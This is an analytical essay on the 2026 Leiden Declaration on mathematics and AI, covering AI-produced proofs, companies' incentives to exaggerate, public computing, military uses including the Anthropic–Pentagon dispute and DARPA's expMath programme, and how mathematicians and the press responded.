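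People outside the companies also treat success in mathematics as a sign of broader AI capability. After the Riemann announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate for AI safety, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams traces the hypothesis's symbolic role to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system told to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. But Bostrom's story is about what an already superintelligent system might do in pursuit of a goal, and it gives no reason to think that only such a system could find a proof.

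Williams thinks models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. He adds that the skills needed for mathematics may resemble those needed to improve AI models. If so, progress in mathematics could speed up AI research, and would matter to governments even if it never made models better at anything else.

### The incentive to exaggerate

Michael Harris told AFP in June that the main AI laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract the investment they needed to survive. The Star reported that Anthropic and SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI develops AI models, had just moved closer to going public, and that people expected OpenAI to follow. The previous week OpenAI had published a video in which Tao praised its products' potential for research. Harris called Tao very generous but thought it unhealthy to keep treating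 one person as the voice of mathematics.

This incentive grew over the year. In November Romero listed the Riemann proof alongside Anthropic's stock market flotation, which he called the biggest in history. A famous proof is useful to a company going public because investors can appreciate it without understanding the product. But companies that sell shares also have a reason to be careful, because securities law penalizes false statements that mislead investors.

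An incentive to exaggerate does not show that a company exaggerated in any particular case. OpenAI's October 2025 posts about Erdős problems were misleading, whereas Anthropic told readers plainly in August that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In its 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind connected mathematics with general intelligence in the first sentence, but soon afterwards admitted that current systems still struggled with general mathematical problems. *Humanity's First Exam*, with its list of embarrassing failures, also came from Google, which tested its own models and its competitors'.

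Accurate statements can still leave a wrong impression. Google DeepMind correctly reported that its systems had reached the level of a silver medallist at the 2024 Olympiad. But contestants have nine hours for the six problems, and the systems needed several days of computing, as Hubert and colleagues acknowledge. A government that wanted to know whether AI could replace a skilled worker would need both facts. It would also need to know how many problems a company had tried and how much each attempt cost. OpenAI left out both figures when it announced its unit distance result.

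Expert advisers can have interests of their own. Some mathematicians work for AI companies or receive early access to their results, as Jacob Tsimerman did before announcing that he was joining OpenAI. Mathematicians who depend on public grants may benefit when a government distrusts commercial AI and pays for an alternative. These ties are no reason to ignore either group, but governments could ask advisers to declare them, as De Bie recommends for authors, and consult several people who don't have them.

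### Regulation

The Leiden Declaration asks governments to regulate the AI industry because of its role in military and surveillance programmes, its tools for spreading misinformation, and its environmental harm. It calls for "significantly increased public oversight" but does not propose a regulator, a licensing system or penalties. Existing law covers these concerns unevenly. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

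Mathematicians have no special expertise in most of these subjects. They could contribute more to a narrow rule about evidence. For example, a government could require any company that cites a mathematical result when selling AI to public bodies to disclose how many problems it tried, how much computing it used, what its staff did and how often the model failed. Companies could still announce their successes, but outsiders would have the information they need to tell whether a success was typical. Officials could enforce the rule without deciding whether a theorem is important.

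### Public computing and its cost

The declaration also asks governments to pay for public alternatives to commercial technology, from online collaboration services to computer clusters for machine learning. It asks mathematical organisations and research funders to support laboratories for automated mathematics that are administratively and financially independent of industry.

Koukoulopoulos (2026), a number theorist at the University of Montreal, made a more ambitious proposal after OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on Tao's blog, he called for a public effort to give academic researchers access to AI as powerful as the companies' own. His model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded together because no single country could easily afford its machines. He compared passive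 scientists to the England football team, which lost the 2026 World Cup semi-final to Argentina after retreating into defence with a 1–0 lead.

He cites Canada's spending on computing and the European Union's planned AI gigafactories as signs that governments are willing to pay. In 2024, Canada committed 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a 20 billion euro fund for the gigafactories, which are very large computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Split among five centres, the fund would provide 4 billion euros each. Mathematicians would have to share the centres with companies and every other science.

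The idea of a CERN for AI also has political support. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for one, and *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank CFG, takes up her call. It proposes giving leading researchers excellent resources and the freedom to choose their own work, with the aim of building AI that people can trust.

Independence from industry may be harder to secure than funding. The gigafactories are partnerships between governments and private investors, so they would not meet the declaration's standard for a research laboratory. Even CERN signed an agreement in October 2026 to develop AI models with the French company Mistral, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*.

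Not all mathematicians want a separation, either. Later that month, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between these three sectors, guided by the mathematical community. Such partnerships would give mathematicians access to strong models much sooner than a new public laboratory could, but would protect them less if a partner withdrew its model or changed its terms.

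The cost of a public laboratory depends greatly on its purpose. Yin and colleagues trained their smaller model in runs of at most 3.4 hours on eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, each run would cost less than $60. At the same price, AlphaProof's main training phase would cost about $3.8 million, which is expensive for a mathematics department but affordable for a national research funder. Only a laboratory training general models to compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's would need anything like a gigafactory.

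A modest public laboratory could therefore test the assumption behind much of the publicity. It could train one model on formal proofs and another on conversation, compare them on tasks from medicine or public administration, and publish the failures along with the successes.

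## Military and surveillance uses

If training on mathematics improves a model's general reasoning, mathematicians' proofs may be helping companies build systems for armies and intelligence agencies. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research as well as they can and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work". It tells them to enter only external partnerships that respect its values, and says that collaborations with companies must also respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about corporate policies and priorities.

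The Leiden Declaration does not forbid military work. It names warfare, oppression, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy as grave concerns, but does not discuss whether defending a country against invasion is harmful. One mathematician could write navigation software for Ukrainian drones and another could refuse, and both could say they had weighed the consequences as the declaration asks. The test for partnerships is equally open to interpretation. An arms manufacturer that published its proofs and credited its sources could respect all five numbered values, and only the sentence on the duty to care for other people would count against it.

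### Earlier codes and boycotts

The preamble cites the Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists, which researchers in Uppsala, Sweden, published in 1984, during the nuclear arms race. The code tells scientists not to aim their work at applications in war or oppression. They should weigh how likely and how serious the harm from a project is, and if they conclude that the project conflicts with the code, they should stop working on it and publicly state their reasons. The declaration keeps the advice to withdraw but has no equivalent of the ban on military aims or the duty to give reasons.

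Mathematicians have also argued about working for particular employers. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* published a long debate about working for the agency, which employs many mathematicians. Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago wanted the society to cut its ties with the NSA, while a retired NSA mathematician defended the agency's work. Thomas Hales explained how the NSA could have built a back door into a standard method for generating random numbers. In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, more than a thousand people signed a letter urging mathematicians to stop working with police forces, particularly on software that predicts where crimes will happen.

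Mathematicians could easily tell whether they worked for the NSA or on police software, but it is much harder for them to tell whether they are contributing to military AI. The same model may be used to write lesson plans and to analyse intelligence, and a mathematician may have helped to train it simply by publishing a paper.

### From theorems to weapons

The declaration warns that mathematicians who fail to act risk becoming complicit in supporting technologies that threaten much more than mathematics. It does not set out the argument step by step, but its call to industry supplies most of the premises:

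1. AI companies train models on mathematicians' papers and formal proofs.
2. This training makes general-purpose models better at reasoning.
3. Companies sell some of these models for warfare, oppression, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy.
4. Mathematicians who do nothing about this share responsibility for it.

There is good evidence that companies train models on mathematics, as Google DeepMind did with Mathlib and ByteDance with arXiv. But DeepMind's AlphaProof writes only Lean commands, so an army would have little direct use for it. The argument depends on mathematical training having improved a general-purpose model that a military customer then bought. The declaration does not name such a model, and companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to trace the connection.

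The declaration calls the benefit to general reasoning an assumption. Jim Portegies was less cautious. According to Silicon Reckoner's translation, he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that general reasoning skills improve as AI gets better at mathematics. Experiments by Huan, Yin and their colleagues only partly support this. In one, training on ordinary conversation improved programming as much as training on mathematics did, so companies might have built similar military models without mathematicians' help.

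This also creates a tension within the declaration. Its advice to governments is strongest if skill in mathematics is weak evidence of other abilities, whereas the complicity argument is strongest if mathematical training greatly improves those abilities. Both can be partly right, since training on proofs might make a model somewhat better at planning a military operation even though its score on proofs would be a poor guide to how well it plans.

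Companies sell general-purpose models to armed forces. There is much less public evidence that anyone uses them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of citizens, partly because much of the work is classified.

Whether mathematicians are morally complicit in military and surveillance uses of AI surely depends on what they did and what they knew. Someone who designs training problems for a company with military contracts contributes knowingly and could stop. Someone who wrote one of the three million papers on arXiv contributes almost nothing to a model, probably never agreed to the training, and cannot undo it. The declaration recognises that many mathematicians did not expect to be involved in such uses, but its warning about complicity does not distinguish between these two people.

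Mathematics can also benefit the military through publicity, whether or not reasoning skills transfer. A famous proof can help a company attract investors, whose money also pays for models it sells to the military. Mathematicians who check the proof or praise it in public contribute to this more directly than those whose papers the company trained on.

### DARPA's programme for mathematics

In March 2025, DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, invited proposals for a three-year programme to speed up pure mathematics with AI. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) aims to increase the rate of progress "by orders of magnitude". The AI system must break a theorem into lemmas, translate them into a formal language such as Lean, prove them, and turn the proofs back into ordinary language. Separate teams test it, for example by removing a lemma from a research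 paper and checking whether the system can supply and prove it. The target is to succeed on 90% of the problems and to work a hundred times faster than a graduate student working by hand.

The call particularly seeks tests in three fields, with the Riemann hypothesis as its example for number theory. Applicants were told to plan for a January 2026 start. Williams reported that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

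Under the heading of national security, the call lists hard problems that better mathematics might help solve, including faster factoring of semiprimes, more precise climate models, quantum computing, food security and cybersecurity. It lists no weapons. Factoring semiprimes is the item most relevant to surveillance. A semiprime is a product of two primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring semiprimes hundreds of digits long, so anyone with a fast method could read other people's messages. If the method were public, though, people would also know to change their encryption.

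DARPA (2025) replied, "This program focuses on pure math," when asked whether it was interested in effects beyond mathematics. In *Researchers consider expMath to use artificial intelligence (AI) for fundamentally reshaping mathematics*, the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics described the program's goal as accelerating military technological progress. Both descriptions are fair, because DARPA ranks proposals first by scientific merit and then by what they contribute to its mission, including the "national security technology base". Reim, in *Debrief*, mentions fluid dynamics as an area that might benefit, and a better understanding of it would help engineers design missiles as well as airliners and wind turbines.

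UCLA (2026) announced a $5 million contract under the programme. Wei Wang leads the team, which includes Andrea Bertozzi, Terence Tao and Amit Sahai. According to Silicon Reckoner, Tao wholeheartedly endorsed the Leiden Declaration in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026.

Tao's two commitments are compatible, because the declaration does not exclude military funding, and expMath fits some of its values better than most work with AI companies does. DARPA strongly encourages teams to release their software under open-source licences and keep it in public repositories, where any mathematician can study it. The programme fits less well with the item on human authorship, since DARPA's *expMath* describes the goal as an "AI co-author". Open release also means that the researchers cannot choose who uses their software, and foreign armies could download it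 too.

Mathematicians who avoid DARPA's money may still rely on companies interested in its expMath programme. Harmonic, whose software checked the solution of Erdős problem 728, and Math Inc., which formalized the primitive sets proof, both presented at an expMath event attended by more than 130 people. Their presentations do not show that either company received funding.

The declaration's advice to evaluate consequences is especially hard to follow in pure mathematics. In 1940, the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for the theory of numbers. Less than four decades later, number theory had become the basis of the RSA encryption system. A mathematician deciding whether to join expMath can judge the contract's terms and the funder's stated aims, but can hardly foresee how someone will use a lemma decades from now.

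### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The military used Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on a contract that would allow any lawful use, but Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses.

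On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) why the company would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He argued that the law had not kept up with the technology, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He said such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, and he had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

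President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. They ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on unrelated work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

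OpenAI announced its own agreement within days. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims stronger safeguards than Anthropic had, but the contract permits "all lawful purposes". The contract stops the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract refers to these rules as they stood at signing, so the department could not weaken the limits by changing its policy. The company also runs the model only in its own cloud because, it says, a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

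The original wording on surveillance did not mention data bought from companies. On 2 March, OpenAI published an addition that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. This covers the example Amodei had given four days earlier, so the public dispute may have improved a competitor's contract. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Critics remained doubtful. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that the limits would hold.

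Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, and added Oracle later that day. Google's agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News.

The courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, which the government based on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation under one law. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other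 law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Department of War "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

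In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the military's classified work had already moved from Claude to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, after missing its end-of-August target because so many systems relied on it. An executive at Palantir, whose Maven system had used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence, said on television that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to play down the disruption.

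Bachman cites this dispute against the declaration. He argues that some developers are resisting precisely the uses it condemns, and that the relationship between leading AI companies and harmful applications is more complicated than it suggests. Anthropic did accept serious consequences for its refusal. But the declaration's list begins with warfare, and Anthropic was willing to keep supplying models for operational planning, cyber operations and foreign intelligence. It resisted a narrower set of uses than Bachman implies, and eight other companies reached agreements with the Pentagon.

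Bachman also finds it odd that the declaration describes AI's dangers to society without mentioning its wider benefits. The preamble mentions enthusiasm for AI's potential to yield discoveries, but he is right that the declaration lists no benefits outside research. This omission matters for anyone following the advice to weigh consequences, because a mathematician who stops improving a general-purpose model withholds help from medical as well as military users, and the declaration gives no guidance on how to compare the two.

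### Harris and Hales on formalization

In Silicon Reckoner, Michael Harris writes that he is "thoroughly convinced" that the future of formalized mathematics is to accompany the development of autonomous weapons and reliable mass surveillance, whether or not technology companies are involved. This was one of his reasons for defending the idea of forbidding anyone to formalize his papers.

When Harris mentioned the idea to Hales at the congress in July, Hales accused him of irresponsibility. Hales thought Harris would set an example that could eventually license industry to build bridges that collapse and aeroplanes that crash. Harris considers that danger exceedingly remote. Hales did not have time to explain how the example could lead to such failures, and Harris does not explain the steps in his own prediction either.

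Formal methods can do what both men describe. In the 2010s, another DARPA programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, used formally verified software to protect an unmanned helicopter from hackers. The same methods can make a passenger aircraft safer and a military drone harder to stop. Engineers who verify such software use proof assistants, but they have little use for formal proofs in Harris's field, number theory, so forbidding the formalization of his papers would have almost no effect on weapons or aeroplanes. People who develop proof assistants face a harder choice, because their work improves the tool for all its users.

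Hales's argument is stronger when applied to those developers. If people who worry about weapons stopped working on Lean, a larger share of the remaining developers would probably have military or commercial aims, and civilian engineers would lose some of the help they now get for free.

### What withdrawal could achieve

If every mathematician stopped working with AI companies, the companies would still have the papers on arXiv, Mathlib under its permissive licence, and models already trained on both. They can also produce formal mathematics themselves, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

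How much AI companies would lose from a boycott depends on how much mathematicians contribute now. Tony Feng, who has extensive experience with leading models, told Harris that people overestimate the role of deliberate training. He said that most academics who collaborate with AI companies only give feedback or work on side projects for fun, and that he imparted none of his own expertise when he trained models himself. Other people have repeatedly told Harris that mathematicians are deeply involved and that industrial secrecy hides how deeply. If Feng is right, a boycott would do little to slow the technology.

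Mathematicians have more influence over a company's reputation. OpenAI needed respected outsiders to vouch for its unit distance proof. If they had refused, the announcement would have been less persuasive, but mathematicians would also have lost the simpler proof and the missing citations that these outsiders supplied.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier can only delay a determined customer, even when its product is hard to remove. An individual researcher is usually much easier to replace than Claude was. The dispute also made the next refusal less likely to work. Michael told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake, and the department now buys from several companies.

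Not wanting to take part can be a good reason to withdraw, even if withdrawing changes nothing. But the declaration warns about failing to act, and someone who leaves quietly does little to inform colleagues or the public. The Uppsala Code's requirement to state one's reasons would make withdrawal more useful, and the working group could have kept it without banning any kind of research.

The clause on freedom of conscience helps people who would rather stay and object, but events at Google show its limits. In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for restrictions on military use similar to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). By May, Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Speaking openly had not given the workers a say in the decision. It becomes harder to speak openly once a model is on a classified network,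 because employees who know how the military uses it may be legally forbidden to tell anyone. Mathematicians who want a company to accept restrictions therefore have the best chance of being heard before it signs the contract.

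## Endorsements, press coverage and refusals to sign

Nobody can enforce the Leiden Declaration, so its influence depends partly on how many people support it and who they are. More than 130 people had signed when it came out on 2 June 2026, according to Gizmodo, while AFP's report in The Star put the number at over 150. Later in June, Harris reported more than 2,100 signatories, and Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* reported more than 2,300. When Gowers wrote about the declaration in July, over 3,000 people had signed. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page listed 4,176 names on 23 September and 4,443 on 13 November.

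More than half of the signatures therefore came in the first month. Only about five people a day signed between the two autumn dates, although OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers during that time.

### What a signature means

The Leiden Declaration's *Terms of participation* allow anyone aged 16 or over to sign, whatever their profession. Most of the 4,443 signatories give a university as their affiliation, but not all are mathematicians. The list includes a Brazilian diplomat, a high-school student from Évian-les-Bains and a data scientist at a shipping company in Chennai.

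On the Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page, people can confirm their identity by logging in with ORCID, a free system of identifiers for researchers, or by clicking an emailed link that expires after 20 minutes. Both methods show that the signatory controls an account or mailbox, but they don't prove who the signatory is. A university email address earns an extra badge, and moderators can award another if, for example, a faculty web page matches the entry. The site approves low-risk signatures automatically. Organisations may not sign, but in September the list included a Romanian association.

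The number of signatories is also hard to compare with the size of the profession, but Hendrik De Bie's survey of AI statements gives a rough idea of scale. The papers he examined came from two of arXiv's 32 mathematical categories in a single week and had about 300 authors. Thousands of people probably post mathematics on arXiv in a week, so the signatories are likely to be a small minority of research mathematicians.

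Signatories state that they support the text, but they don't have to agree with every clause. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed and used the optional comment to say that allowing only human authors was "already (!) unrealistic". The declaration insists on peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, but Eric Brandwein of the University of Buenos Aires, who also signed, commented that mathematicians could do without journals. He would prefer interactive web pages with some way of certifying that reviewers had checked them.

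Under the terms, the working group would not automatically transfer existing signatures to a materially different declaration. This protects people from having their names attached to a text they never read, but it also gives the group a reason not to revise the declaration. An updated version might have to start again with no signatures, even if the only change was to a passage that new AI systems had made obsolete.

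### Endorsements and announcements

The Leiden Declaration's *News* page distinguishes institutions that support the text from those that only announced it. Supporters include the IMU, the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, the Alfréd Rényi Institute in Budapest, and the Mexican, Turkish and Norwegian mathematical societies. Institutions that only announced it include the London Mathematical Society, the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge and several universities, some of which employ the declaration's authors.

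Oxford Mathematics (2026) said that the Isaac Newton Institute had endorsed the declaration, but the News page mentions only an announcement. In the same notice, Oxford Mathematics described the sixteen authors as the declaration's signatories.

The endorsements from Mexico and Turkey matter because all sixteen authors worked in Europe or the United States. Individuals have also signed from cities including Ibadan, Khartoum, Havana and Manila. These signatures are better evidence of international interest than the IMU's endorsement, which was a decision by its leadership.

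### Why Scholze, Tao and others support it

Peter Scholze already does his mathematics without AI, so he would have to change very little to follow the declaration. Its preamble defends his right to keep working this way, and it warns about incentives that could put people who make the same choice at a disadvantage.

Terence Tao, who uses AI a great deal, gave a more general reason for endorsing the declaration. In his announcement of it, he said that mathematicians had long left many of their goals and values implicit. Supervisors passed them on to students informally, and referees did so through peer review. Tao argued that this worked while the community mostly made its own decisions, but works less well once companies help decide what mathematicians work on, because company executives usually lack this training. In his endorsement, he added that mathematicians should have been discussing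 these questions systematically years ago.

This is a good argument for writing the values down, but a weaker one for the particular recommendations. A company can also ignore a list of values. Tao wholeheartedly endorses both the statements and the recommendations.

Jordan Ellenberg, whose earlier work with Akshay Venkatesh resembles part of the unit distance proof, makes a similar case in his comment on the Leiden Declaration. He calls himself an optimist about AI in mathematics but says that optimism is no reason to ignore possible harm. Other signatories include Kevin Buzzard, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and two more Fields medallists, Maryna Viazovska and Shigefumi Mori. In his comment, Mori says he hopes mathematicians can go on doing research out of curiosity.

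Tao presented the declaration on 24 July in a public lecture, "Mathematics in the Age of AI", at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The Carnegie Mellon institute endorsed it that day. Jim Portegies presented and discussed it on 26 July, and *Nature* published his article "How to prevent AI from harming mathematics" on 27 July. The timing was lucky, since the congress takes place every four years. The congress did not produce general agreement, as Thomas Hales's disagreements there with Michael Harris show.

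### How the headlines compare with the text

The declaration contains five threats and 23 recommendations, and journalists chose different ones for their headlines.

AFP's report in The Star focused on the declaration's advice to governments, saying that it warned them not to believe the hype about AI systems' "maths abilities". The declaration's warning is narrower and concerns companies' incentive to exaggerate and the inference from performance on mathematical tasks to general reasoning ability. Neither point implies that AI is bad at mathematics.

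Mind Matters, a website about natural and artificial intelligence, reprinted part of AFP's story and wrote that the mathematicians were trying to "Make Skepticism Normal Again". In the preamble, however, the mathematicians say that AI may already have begun a significant chapter in the history of mathematics. Most of the threats also assume that AI works. If it never proved anything interesting, hiring committees would be unlikely to start rewarding its use, and companies could not steer research towards problems that suit it. The first threat describes a weakness, but only in "current automated techniques". A Futurism article by Tangermann was more sceptical than the declaration, since it treated proofs that mathematicians had already checked as mere claims.

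The New York Times headline, "As A.I. makes strides in mathematics, mathematicians urge caution", was more accurate because it mentioned both AI's progress and the authors' concern about it.

Scientific American ran a headline about a declaration "to rein in AI use" and a summary about rules that would prevent AI from overpowering humans. But the article itself listed disclosure, peer review and a fairer balance between universities and companies among the most important recommendations. None of these limits how much AI a mathematician may use.

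The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* made the strongest claim in its headline, which has mathematicians telling AI companies to stop using their work without permission. Sixteen people had written the declaration and roughly 150 had signed it, so they could hardly speak for the world's mathematicians. The declaration does oppose training on papers without consent, but in a recommendation that asks mathematical organisations to draft sample licences. The article's summary more accurately described the declaration as a call to mathematicians to confront what the companies were doing.

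The Dutch newspaper NRC used the headline "Laat big tech niet bepalen welke wiskunde ertoe doet" ("Don't let big tech decide which mathematics matters"), which is similar to the fifth threat.

In an editorial on 18 June, *Nature* said that it "wholeheartedly endorses both the declaration process and its conclusions". The headline urged other fields to follow. That call is consistent with the declaration's preamble, which expresses solidarity with other researchers and with creative professions. In a comment on the declaration, an economist at Cairo University urged the American Economic Association and the American Political Science Association to adopt parallel standards, because AI can also produce statistical analyses that look authoritative but misinterpret the results.

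Economists could adopt the advice on disclosure and responsibility almost unchanged. The advice on formal verification would help them much less, because proof assistants cannot check whether their data are sound. *Nature* also has a financial interest, because its publisher, Springer Nature, sells peer-reviewed journals and the declaration says mathematicians must continue to publish in them.

Harris, Portegies and Mateja Jamnik, who helped write the declaration, each wrote one of the twelve publications on the News page. Independent reactions were often favourable. In *End of Civilization News* (2026), published on the day of release, Peter Woit of Columbia called the declaration an excellent attempt to identify threats to the community's intellectual culture. Most people on social media supported it, according to Leiden University, and one teacher planned to spend the first week of a course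 on it.

A commenter in an online discussion of the Leiden Declaration compared it with Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who began publishing textbooks under a shared pseudonym in the 1930s. The commenter noted that Bourbaki cared far more about universality and correctness than about attribution, and required its members to remain anonymous. The comparison is useful because it shows that mathematicians have sometimes done influential work without claiming individual credit. But Bourbaki mainly reorganised known mathematics, and its members published their own research under their own names.

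### Few signatures from AI companies

Few people seem to have signed as employees of large AI companies. Among 600 of the names on the list, one person gives Microsoft as an affiliation and another gives Harmonic, the start-up behind the formalization tool Aristotle. Nobody gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The full list probably has few signatories who name one of those four companies, because if there were 20, a random selection of 600 names would include at least one of them about 94% of the time.

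Some of the companies' mathematicians may still agree with the text. Signatories don't have to list an affiliation, and someone with two jobs may name only the university. Jarod Alper, who co-wrote the declaration, has a second affiliation with Google DeepMind. An employee who signs also publicly supports a document that accuses AI developers of exploiting licences and violating copyright. The working group asked companies to respect their employees' freedom to speak about corporate policy, presumably because it thought some employees lacked that freedom.

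When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, it expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's effect on mathematics, including those who had signed the declaration. In the same announcement, it rejected naming humans as authors of the proofs.

### Why Gowers did not sign

Timothy Gowers took part in the Leiden workshop but did not sign the resulting declaration. He wrote in a July post that he was very glad it existed and that it had done a lot of good by focusing people's minds. He did not sign because he feels uncertain about several assertions and recommendations that the declaration states confidently.

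Gowers returned to the subject in September, after declining to sign a statement by 25 Fields medallists. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he explained that in both cases he had preferred to set out his own position. He denied joining an opposing camp and said he worried that the mathematical community might become bitterly divided.

Gowers agrees with almost all of the eleven recommendations to individuals and doubts only the one on human authorship. He has more reservations about the advice to organisations. For example, he dislikes the present system of journals and would consider it a benefit if a flood of AI-generated papers made that system unsustainable. He still wants the literature organised, because mathematicians could otherwise lose their traditions, but he expects them to find something more innovative than peer-reviewed journals.

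According to Leiden University, some people in the scientific community argued that researchers should embrace AI for the opportunities it creates. Gowers accepts that mathematicians widely hold the five values, but he asks whether they should fight to preserve all of them. He imagines an AI system that solves and formalizes problems on its own and can explain the solutions in as much detail as anyone wants. Mathematicians would then lose the satisfaction of struggling with a problem for years. Gowers would be sad about this, but he finds it hard to argue that everyone else should wait far longer for results because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys the struggle.

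He also questions the value the declaration places on "proper evaluation". Mathematicians can disagree about the significance of a result without either side being clearly wrong, yet hiring committees and prize juries rely on such judgments. The system rewards a few people lavishly, himself included, and often neglects others whose essential work is less visible. He would therefore not be too worried if AI disrupted hiring and funding, but he does worry about researchers without access to good models.

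Gowers thinks the working group underestimates mathematicians' power to protect the autonomy of their field. If a company produced a lot of research that they found dull, he doubts that its money could change their minds. In his experience, mathematicians point out what a system can't yet do, and the company takes this as a challenge. OpenAI's work on the Erdős problems supports him. In October 2025 it was finding old solutions, and seven months later it settled one of Thomas Bloom's ten favourite problems. But a company can influence research without changing anyone's opinion of what is important. A young mathematician who finds a company's problems dull may still work on them if the company offers a job and the university doesn't.

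Gowers's greatest fear, that mathematical understanding could be lost, is much closer to the declaration's concerns. He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The papers and books would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He thinks AI could have a similar effect if people no longer had a reason to become experts. The working group also warns that understanding of the field "may be permanently lost in the process of automation". It hopes to prevent this through measures that include preserving human authorship and peer review. Gowers thinks mathematicians will have to care less about who owns a theorem if they want to preserve that understanding.

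In Silicon Reckoner, Michael Harris replies that mathematics without mathematicians, a common vision in the technology industry, is a political project. He writes that Gowers has been developing a version of this vision since 1999, but acknowledges that Gowers considers it likely and doesn't particularly welcome it. Gowers would have preferred slower progress, but sees no practical way to bring it about. In July he described two occasions on which GPT-5.6 Pro solved, in a single attempt, a problem he liked and had thought hard about. He was quite pleased to see the problems solved, but said it felt like having the rug pulled out from under his feet. Harris could still reply that if enough prominent people call an outcome inevitable, others may stop trying to prevent it.

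In his September post, Gowers discloses that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, gets some models a few days before their release and uses the most expensive ones for free, but he says the company has never paid him. He also has a reason to resent the technology. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights.

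Some signatories hold views close to those of Gowers, who did not sign. Williamson, for example, signed although he, like Gowers, considers the declaration important but rejects its position on authorship. He recorded his objection in the comment that signatories may add, which is limited to 2,000 characters. Gowers needed a long essay to explain his, and signing would have meant endorsing several claims he was unsure about.

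### Calls for a stronger text

Other people thought the Leiden Declaration was too mild, though many of them still signed it. Alexandre Borovik, an emeritus professor at Manchester, called it an important first step but wrote that the situation was much worse than the declaration described. A graduate student at Texas State University thought AI should have no place in mathematics, whereas the preamble leaves that choice to each mathematician.

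Some commenters also raise concerns that the working group left out. A doctoral student in France who rejects AI altogether mentions the poorly paid workers who label training data and the damage to their mental health. A signatory at an Indian research institute in Mohali warns that AI controlled by profit-driven companies will probably widen the gap between the Global South and richer countries.

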